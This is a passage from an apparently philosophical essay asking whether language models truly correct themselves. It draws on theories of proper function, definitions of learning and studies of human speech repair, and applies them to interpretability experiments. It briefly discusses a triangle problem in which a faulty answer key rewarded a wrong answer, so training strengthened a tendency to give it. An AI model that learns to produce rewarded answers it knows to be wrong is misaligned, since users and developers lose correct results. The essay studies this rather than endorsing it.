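The standards for what counts as an error conflict in several of the cases. Haiku's guess of "Pickleball" for the unknown Michael Batkin was reasonable under its early training objective but an error under its later one. In the triangle problem, the faulty answer key rewarded 48, while the model's own derivation gave 24, the answer the developer and any user would want.

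In the strangest case, the replaced rhyme, the user asked for a rhyme with "grab it", so a line ending in "green" was wrong. But Lindsey and colleagues counted a line that ended in the injected word as a success. If Haiku had any plan of its own at that point, it was to end the line with "green".

A model's own standard is the hardest of these to establish. The best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.1 tended to say it had not intended out-of-place words in its answer, unless researchers had injected the matching concepts beforehand. But a model that judged its output only against its own plan could not tell when the plan itself was bad.

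### What a component is for

A standard can also come from what a part is for. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, which is why we call it diseased. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains what an item is for by its history. Roughly, an item has a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing and exists partly because they did it. An item can also get a *derived* function from whatever produced it, if the producer's job is to achieve something by making such items. For example, a faulty can opener is for opening cans even if it has never opened one.

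Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, similarly defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Her fuller wording, which the philosopher Buller quotes, mentions an organism's ancestors and genotype. Under this definition, taken literally, no part of a language model has a function. Millikan's definition is more likely to apply to language models because it also covers tools, words and learned behaviour.

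Whether it applies depends on how closely training resembles selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection that leaves functions encoded in the weights. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Shea, who says that learning from feedback, like evolution, can determine what counts as success. Reinforcement learning with GRPO fits this well, because it tries several solutions and strengthens what the rewarded ones share. Ordinary pre-training is a looser fit, because it adjusts a single set of weights without choosing among rival versions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have significant difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history, although it is about what their activations represent, not what their attention heads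 are for.

If training does give components functions, then the function of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small is to copy the right name, and they keep it when a researcher overwrites their output. They are more like a healthy heart behind a clamped artery than a diseased heart, because they still compute the name.

It is less clear whether backup heads have the function of standing in for other heads. On a historical account, a head has that function only if training kept it because it had stood in for another component before. If training occasionally breaks components, as McGrath and colleagues conjecture, backup heads would have that history. Otherwise, a backup head may have a different function, such as copying names in other kinds of sentence, and its help after an ablation is a side effect. Normalisation's compensation for missing heads is almost certainly a side effect, because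 developers include normalisation to keep training stable.

On Millikan's account, function depends on history, so if a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person came together by pure chance, its heart would not be for pumping. Millikan accepts this consequence, though some readers will find it odd. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of GPT-2 Small, none of the resulting model's heads would be backups in the functional sense, even though every ablation would give the same result as in the trained model.

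The philosopher Robert Cummins, whom Millikan discusses, avoids this by defining a part's function as what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On that view, both the backup heads and normalisation have the function of compensating. But clouds would also have the function of making rain, and something that cannot pump could not have the function of pumping. With this definition, Cummins can describe how a network compensates for damage, but he cannot say that the damaged part has failed.

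In the couplet, Haiku's planning mechanism produced "rabbit", so that plan had the derived function of ending the line in a rhyme. The plan "green" had no such function, because researchers produced it. The couplet failed to rhyme even though the later features that write towards a planned word worked normally. If Haiku had a mechanism for checking a plan against the first line, it failed, but the experiment gave no sign of one. A developer would want to know whether the check was missing or broken, because a missing check has to be trained in, while a broken one may need only a stronger signal.

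Millikan's two routes to a function lead to opposite conclusions about the triangle problem. Training strengthened the tendency to write 48, so by the tendency's own history, its function is to write 48. But Anthropic set up the training to produce a model that answers correctly. If the model derives its function from that purpose, the tendency is a defect caused by training under abnormal conditions, with a wrong answer key. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum discussion, traces such a chain of purposes from a language model back to gradient descent, and then to the people who designed it. An account of function can make the choice of which link sets the standard explicit, but it can't settle that choice.

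A rule that a model picks up during a conversation might also have a function. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a proposal that models acquire some functions from their context during use. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's derived functions extend to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime. If this carries over to models, the agent's note about searching every drawer was a malfunction, because the process that produced it was meant to produce useful lessons and the note was not useful.

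### Definitions of learning

Textbook definitions of learning often require a lasting change in the learner. Domjan's, for example, defines it as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. In *What is learning?*, De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013) object that such a change is very difficult to detect. They instead define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment.

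A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus or action at a single moment. Examples are a light that is always followed by food and a single lever press followed by food, since the organism's own behaviour counts as part of its environment. Jumping at a loud bang isn't learning, because only one stimulus is involved. The effect on behaviour can come late, as when a rat explores an empty maze and shows what it has learned only once the maze contains food. The definition does not require the change in behaviour to last, and De Houwer and colleagues state that it need not be an improvement.

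The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* reports that De Houwer and Hughes have since extended this definition from organisms to systems of any kind. The extended definition covers the agent that wrote a date in the wrong format, saw the test fail, and got the next date right in the same conversation. To check that the failed test was the cause, a researcher could remove it from an otherwise identical conversation. The definition also covers the models that became less accurate when their history contained more errors, so learning in this sense can make performance worse.

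The definition may be too broad for language models. De Houwer and colleagues count several stimuli at one moment as a regularity, and almost every prompt contains several words, so almost every answer could count as learning. To avoid this, we have to ask whether the model now responds differently to the *same* situation, and the result depends on how we define the situation.

A model with fixed weights always produces the same probabilities from the same text, so its response to a situation never changes if the situation is the whole text in the context. If the situation is only the latest request, such as "export the deliveries", the response does change after a failed test. In-context learning is a borderline case mainly because the answer depends on which definition is used, and further research on attention heads won't settle whether it counts as learning.

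Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, sorts learning into levels that show the same ambiguity. In *zero learning*, a response is fixed and can't be corrected, whether it is right or wrong. In *Learning I*, the learner changes its response by correcting wrong choices among a set of alternatives. *Learning II* is a change in how Learning I happens, for example in which alternatives the learner considers.

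*Five levels of learning* (Jess, 2019) applies the levels to ordinary software. A service that keeps no information between requests is at zero, an application that recognises a returning user is at Learning I, and changing what the application remembers is Learning II. A language model alone is like the service, and one with a stored conversation is like the application. *The logical categories of learning and communication* (von Goldammer and Paul, 2007) places chess computers at zero and neural networks at Learning I. Neural networks belong there during training, but once training ends they are back at zero, unless we count the text they are given.

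| What happens | Change in behaviour due to a regularity | Enduring change in the mechanism | Bateson's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads take over from ablated ones | No | No | Zero |
| The agent gets the next date right in the same conversation | Yes | No | Zero for the model, I for the model with its conversation |
| The agent follows a saved note in a new conversation | Yes | Only if the note counts as part of the mechanism | Zero for the model, I for the model with its notes |
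| A developer trains the model on the right date format | Yes | Yes | I |
| Training makes the model better at picking up rules from its context | Yes | Yes | II |

A user and a developer can reasonably care about different rows. For the user, the relevant system includes the conversation and the notes, and that system learned the date format. A developer who has tested one version of a model wants to know whether that version has changed, and it hasn't. The main practical objection to mechanistic definitions in psychology is that nobody can inspect an animal's brain for every trace of an experience. The objection is weaker for language models, because a developer can compare two sets of weights number by number.

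De Houwer and colleagues also separate what an individual learns in its lifetime from how its species adapts over generations. A baby's grip reflex may disappear because the brain matures according to its genes, in which case the baby hasn't learned anything. It isn't obvious whether training a model is more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime. Haiku's late refusal is more like a reflex on the first view and a learned habit on the second. Either way, Haiku didn't learn it from the request it was responding to.

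### Speakers who repair their own speech

People also correct themselves using abilities they already have. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs by 53 Dutch-speaking adults describing patterns of coloured dots. A typical one translates as "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". The speaker notices a problem and stops, often says something like "uh" or "sorry", and then says the new version.

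The speakers corrected 218 of their 472 wrong colour names, or 46%. Detection rose from about 15% for colour names earlier in a phrase to 57% for those at the very end. In 30% of all repairs, the speakers replaced something correct with something clearer, such as "a blue spot" with "a blue disc". A revision that follows a correct phrase therefore isn't necessarily a false alarm, and the same may be true when a reasoning model writes "wait" after a correct step.

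Levelt thinks speakers have little or no access to the process that produces their words. Instead, they listen to their own speech, aloud or in their heads, with the same system they use to understand other people, and compare it with what they meant to say and with general standards of good speech. He prefers this account partly because it is simpler, and says the evidence for it is incomplete. If it is right, a person who corrects a slip is doing something similar to Haiku, which recognised a harmful request only after restating it. But Levelt's speakers usually stopped as soon as they noticed an error, though they tended to finish a word that was not itself wrong. Haiku usually completed its sentence even though its harmful-request features were active before the end.

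No step in a repair requires a lasting change in the speaker. In Levelt's account, the monitor sends an alarm to working memory, and the speaker adjusts the current sentence. A speaker can therefore correct "red" to "black" without becoming less likely to make the same slip on the next pattern.

Later experiments suggest that people may even remember an error better than its correction. In *Do speakers and listeners remember the speech errors or the repairs*, Lakhani and Nozari (2022) had 60 people name a highlighted picture. Sometimes the highlight jumped to another picture, and the speakers had to replace the first name with the second. As in an ablation, the researchers created the error, since the first name was right when the speaker began to say it. In a surprise test, speakers recognised the abandoned words more accurately than the replacements. Listeners did too if they had clicked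 on the wrong picture before the correction, but they recognised the replacements more accurately if they had waited.

People do repeat their slips of the tongue. In experiments with word pairs, speakers who had said "beg pet" instead of "peg bet" were more than four times as likely to slip on the same pair several minutes later. After 48 hours, the effect was gone. D'Angelo and Humphreys found that failing to retrieve a word that is on the tip of the tongue makes the same failure more likely next time. But people who eventually retrieved the word, alone or with a spelling cue, learned from the correction.

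People can therefore correct an error without learning from it, and sometimes they learn the error instead. So it would be inconsistent to deny that models correct themselves just because they show no lasting change. Still, talking changes a speaker for at least a few minutes without anyone deciding to store anything, whereas a model's weights stay the same however long it talks, and whatever carries over is in the text.

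### Self-correction, habit or a matter of degree

One argument that models really correct themselves starts with the SAT puzzles, where Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong solutions without spoiling any right ones. The revisions depended on what the model had written and moved it closer to the standard, which is all we require of a speaker who says "sorry, black". But a model could get the same results by solving every puzzle again more carefully, without noticing any errors. OLMo-3's response to planted errors partly counters this objection.

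The opposing view is that these are trained habits that happen to be useful. OLMo-3 also stopped after some correct steps, and a small Llama model learned to restart more often but no more successfully. The corrections also seem to depend little on whether the model made the error itself. Off-topic text alone could make Llama-3.3-70B restart, and many models in Tsui's tests corrected an error more readily in the user's text than in their own. On this view, a model checks whatever text is in its context for errors, including its own.

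Levelt's account weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. If people understand their own speech with the same system they use for other people's, they can treat their own words like someone else's and still correct themselves. But Levelt's speakers also compare their words with what they intended to say, which no listener has access to. A model would do the same if it checked its words against information about what it had intended to write that a reader could not get from the text. The best evidence of this comes from the tests in which Claude Opus 4.1 disowned inserted words, though researchers asked the model about a word instead of waiting for it to correct one. A stronger test would alter the record of the model's intention partway through an ordinary answer, leave the text unchanged, and measure whether spontaneous corrections became more or less frequent.

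Researchers can also treat self-correction as a matter of degree. They can measure how much more often a model revises after an error than after a correct step, how many errors it fixes, how many right answers it changes to wrong ones, how long the change lasts, and whether it helps with new cases. This avoids an argument about words and lets a thermostat count as self-correcting, but to a lesser degree than a person.

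These measures don't combine into a single scale. A reasoning model may catch most of its arithmetic errors but keep nothing for the next conversation. An agent with saved notes may keep a lesson for months, but the lesson may be wrong. Neither is simply better at correcting itself. Whether a correction lasts doesn't matter to someone who needs one sum checked, but it does to someone who exports the same invoices every week, because a correction that isn't kept has to be made again each time.
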